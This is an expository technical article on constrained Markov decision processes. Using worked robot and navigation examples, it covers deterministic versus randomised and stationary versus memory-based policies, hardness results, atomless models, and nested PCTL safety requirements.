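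Even so, forbidding randomisation never lowers the best achievable reward by more than the reward of one job. The best randomised policy takes at most one job with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the robot skips that job, its policy is deterministic and still within the limit, and it loses only that job's expected reward under the randomised policy. The loss therefore cannot exceed 12, the reward of the largest job. The largest actual loss is just under 6. It occurs, for example, at a limit slightly below 6, where the best deterministic policy earns 22 and the best randomised policy earns nearly 28.

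A similar bound holds in any finite discounted problem with one limit. Denardo and colleagues showed that the planner can reach the randomised optimum with a lottery between two deterministic policies that differ at one state. The safer of the two must meet the limit, because the lottery's safety is an average of theirs. Using the safer policy alone therefore loses at most the difference in reward between the two. With a thousand small jobs, this difference may be negligible. With the three routes, a single decision determines the whole outcome, so the difference is 8 and the loss comes close to 5.

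The loss can be as large as the whole range of possible rewards. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory of CMDPs, gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right gets 1 point of reward and 1 point of safety. An agent that starts on the left can stay there for nothing, or move right for 1 point of reward and −1 point of safety. The expected safety score must be at least 0. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.51:

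- Always moving earns a reward of 1 but has a safety score of −0.02, so it fails.
- Always staying earns 0.49, the lowest reward of any policy, and is the only deterministic policy that meets the limit.
- Moving with probability 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, meets the limit exactly and earns 0.98.

The deterministic planner has to use the worst policy in the model because the best one misses the limit by 0.02.

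### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

The three-job problem is a small case of the knapsack problem, in which a packer chooses whole items to maximise total value within a weight limit. Here the rewards are the values and the damages are the weights. Any knapsack problem can be written as a CMDP in the same way, with one state for each item and a choice in each state between taking the item and skipping it. A fast method for finding the best deterministic policy in every CMDP would therefore also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

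The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. With 30 jobs there are more than a billion combinations. The randomised version can be solved using only a sorted list of ratios.

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, finds that a single step of planning contains the knapsack problem. When an action can lead to several next states, the planner must choose how much reward to require from each, and requiring more raises the expected cost. If the only options for each state are zero and a fixed amount, this is the same as choosing whether to pack each item.

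*Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, by Feinberg (2000), proves hardness through the Hamiltonian cycle problem instead. The problem is to decide whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. This is a classic hard problem, and Feinberg shows that it is a special case of finding an optimal deterministic policy for a discounted problem with constraints.

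*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short proof. Each node of the network becomes a state, and each link out of a node becomes an action that always follows that link. The agent starts at node 1. It earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves that node and nothing elsewhere. The discount factor is 1/2.

A stationary deterministic policy always takes the same link out of a given node. The agent therefore either never comes back to node 1, which gives a return of 1, or comes back every m steps. In the latter case its return is

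1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ).

The loop cannot pass through the same node twice, so m is at most the number of nodes, and it equals that number only if the loop is a Hamiltonian cycle. Filar (2006), in *Controlled Markov Chains, Graphs, and Hamiltonicity*, illustrates the link between policies and cycles with a network of four nodes in which every node has a link to every other. Under the rewards above, its policies give these returns:

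| Path from node 1 | Return |
|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1, and so on | 16/15, or 1.067 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, and so on | 8/7, or 1.143 |
| 1 → 2 → 1, and so on | 4/3, or 1.333 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3, and so on | 1 |

If the return must be at least 16/15 and at most 16/15, the only deterministic policies that meet both limits are those that visit all four nodes. A planner that could always determine whether some deterministic policy meets two such limits could therefore determine whether any given network has a Hamiltonian cycle. One limit is enough if the planner can also minimise the return, because the lowest deterministic return that is at least 16/15 equals 16/15 exactly when a Hamiltonian cycle exists.

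The proof does not work for lotteries. An agent that goes back and forth between nodes 1 and 2 with probability 0.2, and otherwise follows the path that never returns to node 1, has an expected return of 0.2 × 4/3 + 0.8 × 1 = 16/15. It meets both limits without visiting node 4.

Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, credit Feinberg (2000) and Dolgov (2005) with the result that computing deterministic policies is NP-complete. This means that the yes-or-no version of the problem is NP-hard and that a proposed policy can be checked quickly. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, recast the search as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

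This kind of hardness is worst-case and depends on the planner's task. With a single limit on expected cost, finding a deterministic policy that meets it is easy, because the planner can minimise the cost as in an ordinary MDP. McMahan notes that even this task is NP-hard with two or more such limits.

### Using chance events as a coin

Everything so far assumes that a deterministic policy has no memory. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues point out in *Divide and Conquer* (2025) that deterministic policies with memory can dominate stationary deterministic ones. One reason is that a policy with memory can base its action on an earlier random event, so it gets the effect of randomising while remaining deterministic.

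If the robot's owner allows at most 0.5 expected discounted workshop days, the best stationary deterministic policy is always to drive carefully, which earns 30, while the best randomised policy earns 37.

With memory, the robot can drive fast until its first breakdown and carefully ever after. Let x be the expected discounted number of workshop days under this policy. A fast day ends without a breakdown with probability 0.75, and the robot then faces the same prospects a day later. Otherwise it spends one day in the workshop and never breaks down again. With a discount factor of 0.8,

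x = 0.8 × (0.75x + 0.25),

so x = 0.5. The expected discounted number of fast days is 1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 2.5, the same as for the best randomised policy, and the reward is again 37.

In this model, memory removes the staircase. If the robot drives carefully today, its expected total of workshop days can be anything from 0 to 0.67, depending on what it does later. If it drives fast today, the total can be anything from 0.2 to 0.83. Together, these ranges cover every total from 0 to 0.83. For any total the owner sets in that range, the robot can choose an action today that leaves it with an attainable total for tomorrow, and it can repeat the calculation each day. It only has to remember the current target, which may change depending on whether it breaks down.

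The three jobs offer fewer opportunities to use chance events in place of randomisation. Suppose job 1 causes 2 units of damage with probability 1/2 and none otherwise, and the robot can observe no other chance event before choosing the remaining jobs. At a limit of 2, it can take job 1 and then take job 2 only if job 1 did no damage. Its expected damage is 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 2 and its reward is 6 + 1/2 × 10 = 11, which matches the randomised optimum. At a limit of 5, it can take jobs 1 and 3, and add job 2 only if job 1 did no damage. This earns 23, compared with 22 for the stationary policy and 24 for the randomised one. At a limit of 4, using the outcome of job 1 gains nothing, because the randomised optimum requires a probability of 1/3 and that outcome only provides a probability of 1/2.

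For the three routes, memory is no help at all. The robot makes its only decision at the start, before anything random has happened.

### When every state has probability zero

With a richer set of observations, the planner can choose between routes with any probabilities it likes without randomising. Suppose the robot reads the air pressure before it leaves the depot, and the reading is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The robot takes route C if the reading is below 4/9 and route A otherwise. Even if air pressure has no effect on the roads, this rule gives a safety of 0.95 and a reward of 5.56, the same as the lottery. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 1 traces the whole line between A and C. The reading is part of the state, so the rule is a stationary deterministic policy and needs no memory.

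Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove a general result of this kind for atomless models. An MDP is atomless if no single state has a positive probability, either as the starting state or as the next state after any action:

μ(x) = 0 and p(y | x, a) = 0 for all states x and y and every action a available in x,

where μ is the starting distribution and p gives the transition probabilities. In a discounted atomless MDP with bounded rewards and a fixed starting distribution, every policy has a stationary deterministic counterpart with exactly the same expected totals on every criterion. Forbidding randomisation therefore costs nothing, and the frontier is convex. The result also covers certain undiscounted problems in which every run ends, and there the model may have one special state, with no further rewards or costs, for runs that have ended.

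For a single decision, the result follows from an older theorem by Lyapunov. The robot's rule amounts to a set of readings at which it takes route C. Each possible set gives a pair of values, the expected reward and the safety, and Lyapunov's theorem implies that these pairs form a convex set as long as no single reading has positive probability.

Longer runs are harder because a stationary policy must use the same rule at every step. Feinberg and Piunovskiy's earlier results, from 2002, allowed the rule to change with the time step. For stationary rules, they first show that a continuous path joins the occupancy measures of any two deterministic policies, and that every point on the path is also the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. With one criterion, the achievable values therefore form an interval, and induction extends the result to more criteria. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau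 (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, prove the result differently for a wider class of state spaces. They also show that, without the atomless condition, a stationary policy that randomises among at most d + 1 actions in each state can match any policy on d criteria, so three actions per state suffice for reward and safety.

Rozada and colleagues call the atomless condition mild, since physical systems with continuous states usually contain noise. A drone in gusty wind, for instance, has no chance of reaching exactly the same position and speed twice. But the condition must hold at every state, and many realistic models break it somewhere. A delivery robot that always starts from the same dock with a full battery has a single starting state with probability 1. If it makes its only decision there, the frontier is a full staircase again.

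Digital sensors also break the condition, but with less effect. If the pressure gauge shows one of 256 equally likely values, the robot can choose between A and C only with probabilities that are multiples of 1/256. The frontier is again a staircase, but no step is higher than 8/256, or about 0.03 units of reward.

### Reasons for and against randomising

Many researchers want deterministic policies despite the loss of reward. Röpke and colleagues give safety, accountability and interpretability as the usual reasons. McMahan argues that decision systems should be predictable, and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. In *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Schmalz and Trevizan add that machines working in a team are harder to coordinate when each one randomises, that random choices in medicine can raise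 ethical problems, and that aviation rules may forbid them.

Schmalz and Trevizan also give an example in which randomising meets the limits on average but breaks one of them on every trip. A vehicle has three ways to travel, and the planner wants to spend as little money as possible while using at most 5 units of fuel and 5 units of time.

| Way to travel | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
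| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The best randomised policy travels slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. It averages 4.2 units of fuel, 5 units of time and a cost of 2.6, but every slow trip takes too long and every fast trip uses too much fuel. Travelling at medium speed has a higher cost of 7 but meets both limits every time, and Schmalz and Trevizan say that it would be preferable in many practical applications.

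This is a strong objection if the limits are meant to hold on each trip. But in that case a limit on the average is the wrong requirement, and banning randomisation doesn't reliably fix it. As Schmalz and Trevizan acknowledge, a deterministic policy can also break a limit on individual runs when its actions have random effects. The safety argument has a similar weakness when safety means the probability of avoiding an accident, because a lottery with a safety of 0.95 causes accidents as often as a deterministic policy with the same safety.

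A planner that may randomise never earns less reward at a given cost limit than one that may not, and when the limit applies to expected cost, it can find the optimum efficiently by linear programming. Small changes in the limit also produce only small changes in its reward, unless the limit is already close to the strictest one possible. This matters when the limit is only a rough estimate.

Some of the objections to randomising have partial remedies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests generating the random choices from carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers, which would let an investigator replay a run and see the same choices. The post adds that problems of accountability and explanation would remain, since nobody can give a customer a good reason for the result of the draw.

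A deterministic policy can be as hard to justify as a lottery. For example, a robot might take the dangerous road whenever the air pressure is below a certain value, even if air pressure has nothing to do with the roads. Other deterministic policies are easy to explain, such as driving fast until the first breakdown and carefully after that.

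## Why can stationary policies leave gaps even when they randomise?

In a discounted problem with a fixed start, stationary randomised policies can achieve every trade-off that other policies can. But if safety means never reaching an unsafe state in an endless run, a policy that takes a risk with even a small probability at each visit to a state can be certain to take it eventually. Stationary policies may then miss almost the whole frontier.

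### Trying and waiting

Omidi and colleagues give an example with three states: a start, a goal and a failure state. At the start, the agent can wait, which keeps it there, or try. A try reaches the goal with probability 0.1(1 − β) and the failure state with probability 0.1β, where β is between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the agent stays at the start. It can never leave the goal or the failure state. The planner wants to maximise the probability of reaching the goal while keeping the probability of failure within a limit.

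Suppose a stationary policy tries with probability x at each visit to the start. If x = 0, the agent waits forever and never fails. If x is positive, the agent leaves the start with probability 0.1x at each step, so it is certain to leave eventually. It fails with probability 0.1βx at each step, so its overall probability of failure is

0.1βx / 0.1x = β.

The x cancels, so an agent that tries once in a million steps is just as likely to fail as one that tries at every step, though it takes much longer to leave.

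The table compares several policies for β = 0.2.

| Policy | Probability of reaching the goal | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 1 |
| Try with any fixed positive probability at each visit | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lottery: always try with probability 0.8, otherwise always wait | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Try up to 15 times, then wait forever | 0.635 | 0.841 |

If the required safety is 0.84, the only stationary policy that is safe enough is to wait forever, which never reaches the goal. The lottery reaches it with probability 0.64. With lotteries, the best probability of reaching the goal is 4(1 − d) for any required safety d between 0.8 and 1. With stationary policies, it is 0.8 up to d = 0.8 and then drops to 0, so their frontier is a staircase again, even though they can randomise freely.

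Omidi and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 1. For any ε between 0 and 1, they set β = 1 − √ε and require a safety of 1 − β(1 − β). A lottery that tries with probability 1 − β meets this requirement and reaches the goal with probability (1 − β)² = ε, while the best stationary policy reaches it with probability 0. With β = 0.01, for example, an agent that keeps trying succeeds 99 times out of 100, and the required safety is 0.9901. The lottery reaches the goal with probability of about 0.98, but a stationary policy can meet the requirement only by never trying.

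The last row of the table shows that the stationary policy falls short because it has no memory. An agent that never randomises, but counts its tries and stops after 15, does almost as well as the lottery. A clock can replace the count. Omidi and colleagues note that some Markov policy, which chooses actions using only the current state and time step, matches the lottery exactly. In this example it tries with probability 0.8 at the first step, 0.58 ten steps later and 0.02 after fifty steps. The probability falls so fast that a fifth of runs never leave the start.

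### One switch between two policies

The planner can still find the best policy by linear programming, but turning the solution into a policy takes more care than in the discounted case. For long-run averages, the program's main variables give the long-run share of time spent on each state-action pair. At a required safety of 0.84, these shares are 0.64 at the goal, 0.16 in the failure state and 0.2 waiting at the start. Trying has a share of zero because each run contains only finitely many tries. Normalising the shares at the start state gives the policy "always wait", which never reaches the goal.

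The program also has a second table, which describes how runs get from the start to where they settle. In this example its entry for trying is 8, the expected number of tries under the lottery, because 80% of runs try and those runs need ten tries on average to leave the start.

Omidi and colleagues build the optimal policy from both tables, using a method by Krass and Vrieze from *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. It works as follows:

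1. The agent begins with a stationary policy obtained by normalising the second table. Here, that policy is to try at every step.
2. Before each action, the agent switches permanently to another policy with probability z/(z + y), where z and y are the current state's totals in the first and second tables. At the start state, this is 0.2/8.2, or 1/41.
3. After the switch, it follows the stationary policy obtained by normalising the first table. At the start state, that policy is to wait.

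At each visit to the start, the agent therefore switches with probability 1/41 and leaves with probability 40/41 × 0.1 = 4/41. It switches before leaving in one run out of five, so it reaches the goal with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the same as under the lottery. The agent needs only one bit of memory, to record whether it has switched.

Krass and Vrieze also show that a stationary policy is enough if the modeller adds certain states and actions. In the three-state example, one such action could be "give up", which moves the agent to a parking state it can never leave. A stationary policy that gives up with probability 1/41 at each visit, and otherwise tries, then gives the same result as the lottery. The agent has to remember its own decision to stop. A flag for past accidents would not help, because the failure state already records them.

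Ávila and Junca had earlier derived a single stationary policy from the same linear program. Omidi and colleagues show that this policy is optimal when the best solution is safer than required, so that the safety limit has no effect. When the limit does have an effect, the policy may not be optimal.

### How large is the loss in other models?

Omidi and colleagues also give a six-state example, in which the agent can wait or choose one of two moves in every state. When the required safety is 0.85, the switching policy reaches the goal with probability 0.5369. Used alone, the policy it follows before the switch would reach the goal with probability 0.5905, but its safety would be only 0.8125. The policy it follows after the switch would have a safety of 0.9574, but would reach the goal with probability only 0.3832.

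The transition probabilities imply that these two stationary policies differ in only one state, where the safer policy waits forever and the other moves on. Randomising between waiting and moving in that state gives the same result as always moving, just as in the three-state example.

But a stationary policy can do better than 0.3832 by always moving on in that state and randomising between the two moves in another state, taking the riskier one about three times in four. This policy has a safety of 0.85 and reaches the goal with probability 0.497. Requiring a stationary policy therefore lowers the probability of reaching the goal by at most 0.04 here, rather than the 0.15 we would get by comparing with 0.3832.

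A larger test uses Zermelo's navigation problem, in which a ship must cross a river to a port in random winds without hitting the banks or an island. The ship can also anchor in a patch of shallow water, where it stays safe but never reaches the port. The table compares the switching policy with the stationary policy built from the same linear program.

| Required safety | Switching policy reaches port | Stationary policy reaches port | Safety of stationary policy |
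|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6500 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| 0.6692 | 0.669 | 0.620 | 0.712 |
| 0.7614 | 0.555 | 0.512 | 0.790 |
| 0.8750 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.875 |
| 0.9322 | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.938 |
| 0.9500 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.950 |

When the required safety rises just above 0.6691, the safety of the best unconstrained policy, the switching policy's probability of reaching port barely falls, but the stationary policy's falls by nearly five percentage points. Across the twelve safety thresholds that Omidi and colleagues report, the largest relative gain from switching is 15.96%, at a threshold of 0.9322, where it raises the probability of reaching port by only about two percentage points. The two policies do equally well at three of the thresholds.

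These gains are again upper bounds on the loss from requiring a stationary policy, because a better stationary policy may exist. They also apply to a grid model of the river, with transition probabilities estimated from 100 random wind samples for each state and action. Omidi and colleagues point out that their guarantees do not automatically extend to the continuous system.

Anchoring plays the same role here as waiting does in the three-state example. At a required safety of 0.95, the switching policy ends at anchor in 87% of runs and reaches port in 8%. At 0.85, it ends at anchor in 45% and reaches port in 40%. At 0.65, it never anchors permanently, and a third of runs end in an accident.

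### When a stationary policy is enough, or nearly enough

A stationary policy can sometimes get arbitrarily close to the optimum. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that must visit a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9 and, subject to that, maximise its probability of reaching a goal it can never leave. Half of the runs begin at a place where the agent can either search for the checkpoint or go to the goal. Each search finds the checkpoint with probability 0.1, and the agent then returns to the same place. The other half begin at a place where the agent must choose between the checkpoint and the goal.

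In the first of the two places, the best policy searches until it finds the checkpoint and then goes to the goal. In the second, it chooses the goal with probability 0.2. Overall, it visits the checkpoint with probability 0.9 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6.

When the agent is in the first place, a stationary policy cannot take into account whether it has already found the checkpoint, so the agent always risks leaving too early. The policy can make this risk small by having the agent leave rarely. If the agent leaves with probability 0.001 at each step there, it finds the checkpoint first in 99% of those runs and can reach the goal with an overall probability of 0.595. However, this causes a long delay, since the agent makes about a thousand choices on average before it leaves.

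Xuan and Wang prove that if the state also records progress on both tasks, some stationary policy is optimal. In part of the proof, they take any policy that might get stuck before completing either task and change it so that the agent keeps moving. This can only help, because a run that gets stuck counts towards neither task. The argument does not apply to the three-state example, where runs that stay at the start forever count as safe.

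The result of Etessami and colleagues on stationary policies has the same limitation, since it concerns targets that the planner wants to reach with at least a given probability. Always trying reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and failure with probability 0.2, both higher than under the lottery, so it would be the better policy if failure were a second target to reach. The difficulty arises because the planner wants to avoid failure and can do so by reaching neither the goal nor failure. The robot with three routes can't do this, because every trip ends in a delivery or an accident.

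For long-run averages, Luo and Pappas avoid the problem by assuming a single group of recurring states. The three-state example breaks this assumption because a run can settle at the start, at the goal or in failure. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011) study the general case in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*. They prove that a planner optimising several expected long-run averages may need both randomisation and memory even to get close to some Pareto points, but that finite memory is always enough. They also correct an earlier paper that claimed stationary randomised policies could approximate the whole frontier.

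Brázdil and colleagues show that stationary randomised policies can get arbitrarily close to every achievable value if the planner instead wants to maximise the probability that a single run meets all its long-run targets at once. They also show that matching some values exactly takes infinite memory.

Discounting removes the gap because it makes delay matter. Suppose reaching the goal or failing at step t counts as γᵗ in the three-state example, with γ = 0.99. A stationary policy that tries with probability x then has a discounted probability of leaving the start of

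0.099x / (0.01 + 0.099x).

This rises smoothly from 0 to 0.908 as x goes from 0 to 1. The lottery's value is 0.8 × 0.908 = 0.727, and a stationary policy with x of about 0.27 matches it. Both policies reach the goal four times as often as they fail, so they also match on discounted success and discounted failure. The flow equations imply that such a match exists in every discounted problem with a fixed start. Discounted frequencies, unlike the long-run shares, include the tries a run makes before it settles.

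Discounting does not solve the original problem, though. The matching stationary policy fails later than the lottery, but it still eventually fails with probability 0.2, compared with 0.16 for the lottery. With γ = 0.999, the matching policy has to try with probability 0.04 instead of 0.27, and without discounting no positive probability works.

### One policy under several models

Stationary policies can also leave gaps in discounted problems if the planner judges the same policy under more than one set of transition probabilities. For example, a robot's owner might measure reward in normal traffic and safety in heavy traffic. Each set has its own flow equations, so a single table of frequencies can't give both the reward and the safety value.

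Grand-Clément illustrates this with two models and a discount factor of 1/2. In model 1, action 1 takes the agent to a final state, for a total return of 1, while action 2 leaves it where it is with no reward. In model 2, action 2 takes the agent to the final state, for a total return of 4, while action 1 leaves it where it is with no reward.

| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
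| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Either action with probability 1/2 at each step | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Action 1, then action 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Action 2, then action 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

If the first action leaves the agent where it was, the agent should take the other action next. A policy that changes its action after the first step can make use of this, but a stationary policy cannot. The frontier for all policies is the straight line from (0.5, 4) to (1, 2), and every stationary policy is dominated by some policy on that line. The stationary frontier in this example bulges outward, without steps or dents, but it lies below the line.

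In that example the agent only needs to know the time step, but in general it may need to remember what it has observed. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent chooses between two actions at every second step. One action always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the model determines which. A stationary policy that has to do well in both models does best by choosing each action with equal probability, which gives a return of 2.37 in each model when γ = 0.9. An agent that chooses this way once, sees the result and then sticks to the right action gets 4.29, close to the maximum of 4.74.

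If the models differ only in their rewards, a policy has the same table of state-action frequencies in all of them, and a stationary policy is enough. Grand-Clément proves that when the transition probabilities also differ, the achievable set is still convex for history-dependent policies, but it may be non-convex for stationary policies, which may then miss Pareto points. But finding the best history-dependent policy can be hard. Even maximising the unweighted average of the returns in two such models is NP-hard.

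## Why do requirements about future risk at every state break convexity?

A safety probability measured at the start of a run does not limit how dangerous a situation the run may enter later. Suppose the delivery robot must have a safety probability of at least 0.9. One trip in five leads to a flooded underpass, and driving through it ends in an accident half the time. If all other trips are safe, the robot can drive through every time and still meet the requirement. A robot that started at the underpass with the same requirement would have to turn back.

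This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal policy is also optimal for the rest of the problem. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that limits on expected state-action frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates the principle. His example is a multichain model, in which runs can settle in separate groups of states. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning for safety-constrained Markov decision* (2023) points out that problems of reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe set have this structure by definition. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2012) preserves a form of the principle by letting the limit change at later states. In the robot example, lowering the limit at the underpass from 0.9 to 0.5 would make the policy consistent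 but leave the underpass as dangerous as before.

An owner who objects to the underpass itself can use a nested probability requirement, under which the run must, with probability at least p₁ (the outer threshold), visit only states from which the safety probability is at least p₂ (the inner threshold). With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.6, a robot that always drives through the underpass fails, because it stays within qualifying states on only four trips out of five. A robot that takes a road with a 10% accident risk on every trip has the same overall safety probability of 0.9 but meets the requirement, because its safety probability never falls below 0.9 unless it has an accident.

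The two robots differ in their near misses. One trip in ten goes through the underpass without an accident but still fails the nested requirement. Every trip with an accident fails it too, because the safety probability is 0 once an accident has happened. The probability of meeting the requirement (the nested score) is therefore never higher than the ordinary safety probability. An outer threshold of 1 would rule out accidents and make the inner threshold redundant.

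### The requirement in PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a formal language for requirements of this kind. In PCTL, the nested requirement reads:

P≥p₁ [ G P≥p₂ [ G ¬unsafe ] ]

The symbol G means "always" and ¬ means "not". A formula P≥p[…] is true at a state if runs from that state satisfy the condition in brackets with probability at least p. Because the formula is either true or false at each state, it can appear inside another one.

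*Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) gives a less strict example. A system must reach its target with probability at least 0.95, passing only through regions that are safe or that carry a risk below 0.01 of entering an unsafe set at the next step. Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2012), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, apply PCTL to a robot with unreliable sensors and motors. They model its motion as an MDP and generate the robot's policy from a PCTL formula about the regions of its environment.

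### A jump at a single state

A small example shows how a nested requirement breaks convexity. Half of all runs reach a state s, and the other half end safely with no reward. At s, the policy takes a risky action with probability q and a cautious action otherwise, and the run ends after either one. The cautious action is safe and gives no reward, while the risky action gives a reward of 10 and causes an accident half the time. The inner threshold is 0.6.

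The safety probability from s is 1 − 0.5q, so s qualifies as long as q is at most 0.8. Only runs with an accident then fail the requirement, and the nested score is 1 − 0.25q. If q is above 0.8, s doesn't qualify, so every run that reaches s fails, even if the robot takes the cautious action, and the nested score is 0.5. The expected reward is 5q in both cases.

| q | Safety from s | Safety from the start | Nested score | Expected reward |
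|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 |

With the nested score as the measure of safety, the best reward is:

- V(d) = 20(1 − d) for d from 0.8 to 1;
- V(d) = 4 for d above 0.5 and up to 0.8;
- V(d) = 5 for d up to and including 0.5.

The points (0.8, 4) and (0.5, 5) are both achievable, but their midpoint, (0.65, 4.5), is not. A reward of 4.5 requires q = 0.9, which gives a nested score of only 0.5. The planner may randomise and use the whole history here, so neither of the earlier restrictions on policies causes the gap.

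The lottery argument fails because a nested score is not the expected value of a fixed quantity. With ordinary avoidance probabilities, each run alone determines whether it was safe, so the safety of a lottery is the average safety of the policies it mixes. But whether a run meets a nested requirement also depends on what the policy would have done in other runs through the same states. For example, a run that takes the cautious action at s succeeds if q is 0.8 and fails if q is 0.9.

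The jump also depends on using one policy for the whole formula. Ohlmann and colleagues stress that this is the standard reading when the task is to find a policy. Methods for checking a model often allow a different policy for each probability operator. In that case, s would always qualify, because some policy is safe from there. The set of qualifying states would then be fixed in advance, the requirement would reduce to ordinary avoidance, and the frontier would be a straight line from (1, 0) to (0.75, 5). But the inner condition would then show only that the robot could act safely at s, not that it does.

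### Recorded and hidden coins

A lottery can fill the gap if the state records the result of the draw. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before it sets out. After heads it always takes the risky action at s, and after tails it takes it with probability 0.8. Recording the result splits s into two states. The heads version has a safety of 0.5 and does not qualify, while the tails version has a safety of 0.6 and does. The nested score is 0.5 after heads and 0.8 after tails. Its average of 0.65 and the expected reward of 4.5 give the missing midpoint. Changing the odds of the coin gives every point between (0.8, 4) and (0.5, 5), so the frontier becomes convex.

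If the state does not record the coin's result, there is only one state s, and the robot takes the risky action there with probability 0.9. The nested score is then 0.5, so flipping a hidden coin is no better than randomising at s directly.

Recording a coin can also lower the score. Suppose the robot takes the risky action after heads and the cautious action after tails, and heads has probability 0.8. With a hidden coin, q is 0.8 and the nested score is 0.8. With a recorded coin, the score is 0.5 after heads and 1 after tails, which averages 0.6. The robot drives the same way and has the same number of accidents in both cases. The scores differ because the risk at s is 50% when the toss is known to be heads, but 40% when the result is unknown.

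The modeller must therefore decide whose knowledge the inner probability should reflect. Ohlmann and colleagues evaluate the requirement at each history rather than at each state, so any chance event in the history can serve as a recorded coin flip. For example, if the robot passes a traffic light on its way to s, the policy could always take the risky action after a red light and take it with probability 0.8 after a green one. Without the traffic light, the example has a gap because nothing random happens before s except whether the run reaches s.

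### More than one risky state

With several risky states, the planner has to choose which to keep above the inner threshold. Suppose half of all runs reach s, a fifth reach a second state t, and the rest end safely with no reward. The same two actions are available in both states, and the inner threshold is again 0.6. If a state is left below the threshold, the policy may as well always take the risky action there.

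| States kept above the threshold | Nested score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| s and t | 1 down to 0.72 | 0 up to 5.6 |
| s only | 0.8 down to 0.6 | 2 up to 6 |
| t only | 0.5 down to 0.42 | 5 up to 6.6 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 7 |

Each of the first three rows describes a straight line segment, and the last describes a single point. The frontier is the highest reward available from these pieces at each required score. As the owner lowers the required score from 1, the best reward rises steadily to 5.6 at 0.72 and stays there until 0.62. Below that, giving up on t yields more reward, and the best reward rises to 6 at 0.6. It stays flat until 0.45, rises to 6.6 at 0.42, and is flat again until it jumps to 7 at 0.3. Most of the non-convexity here comes from flat stretches followed by slopes, with only one jump.

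The same structure appears in larger models. For a fixed list of histories that must stay above the inner threshold, the lottery argument still holds. If two policies both keep a history above 0.6, so does any mixture of them, and the probability of staying on the list is an ordinary expected value. The region on and below the frontier is therefore a union of convex pieces, one for each list, and such a union need not be convex. The number of pieces can double with each additional risky state.

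This also suggests why the planning problem is hard. Ohlmann and colleagues report in the 2026 version of their paper that finding a stationary randomised policy for a single safety formula in PCTL is NP-hard. They derive this from the problem of colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. Linear programming solves the corresponding problem for ordinary avoidance probabilities.

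The sources disagree about whether any algorithm can always decide if a suitable policy exists when policies may use the whole history. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (2022) describes the problem for general PCTL as highly undecidable. Ohlmann and colleagues list it as unknown, and say that the existing undecidability proofs concern slightly richer languages, such as one with deadlines ("within n steps"). The sources seem to differ on which operators belong to PCTL. Ohlmann and colleagues also list the question as open for the part of PCTL that expresses safety.

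### Computing policies for nested requirements

Ohlmann and colleagues developed an algorithm for a smaller language, Continuing PCTL or CPCTL. Its formulas can combine three kinds of statement with "and":

- a label holds in the current state, such as "goal";
- a label does not hold in the current state, such as "not unsafe";
- with probability at least p, condition Φ₁ holds until Φ₁ and Φ₂ hold together, or forever if that never happens.

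Any of these statements can serve as Φ₁ or Φ₂, so formulas can be nested to any depth. "Always Φ₁" is the special case in which Φ₂ can never be true. CPCTL leaves out "or", statements about the next step alone, and any requirement that a goal eventually be reached.

The condition Φ₁ must still hold when Φ₂ becomes true, which makes it possible to postpone a requirement. If a run is certain to avoid accidents until it reaches a state that satisfies the nested requirement, or forever if it never reaches one, then its current state also satisfies the requirement. A policy that never has an accident therefore meets the requirement for any thresholds, so the algorithm can start from such a policy.

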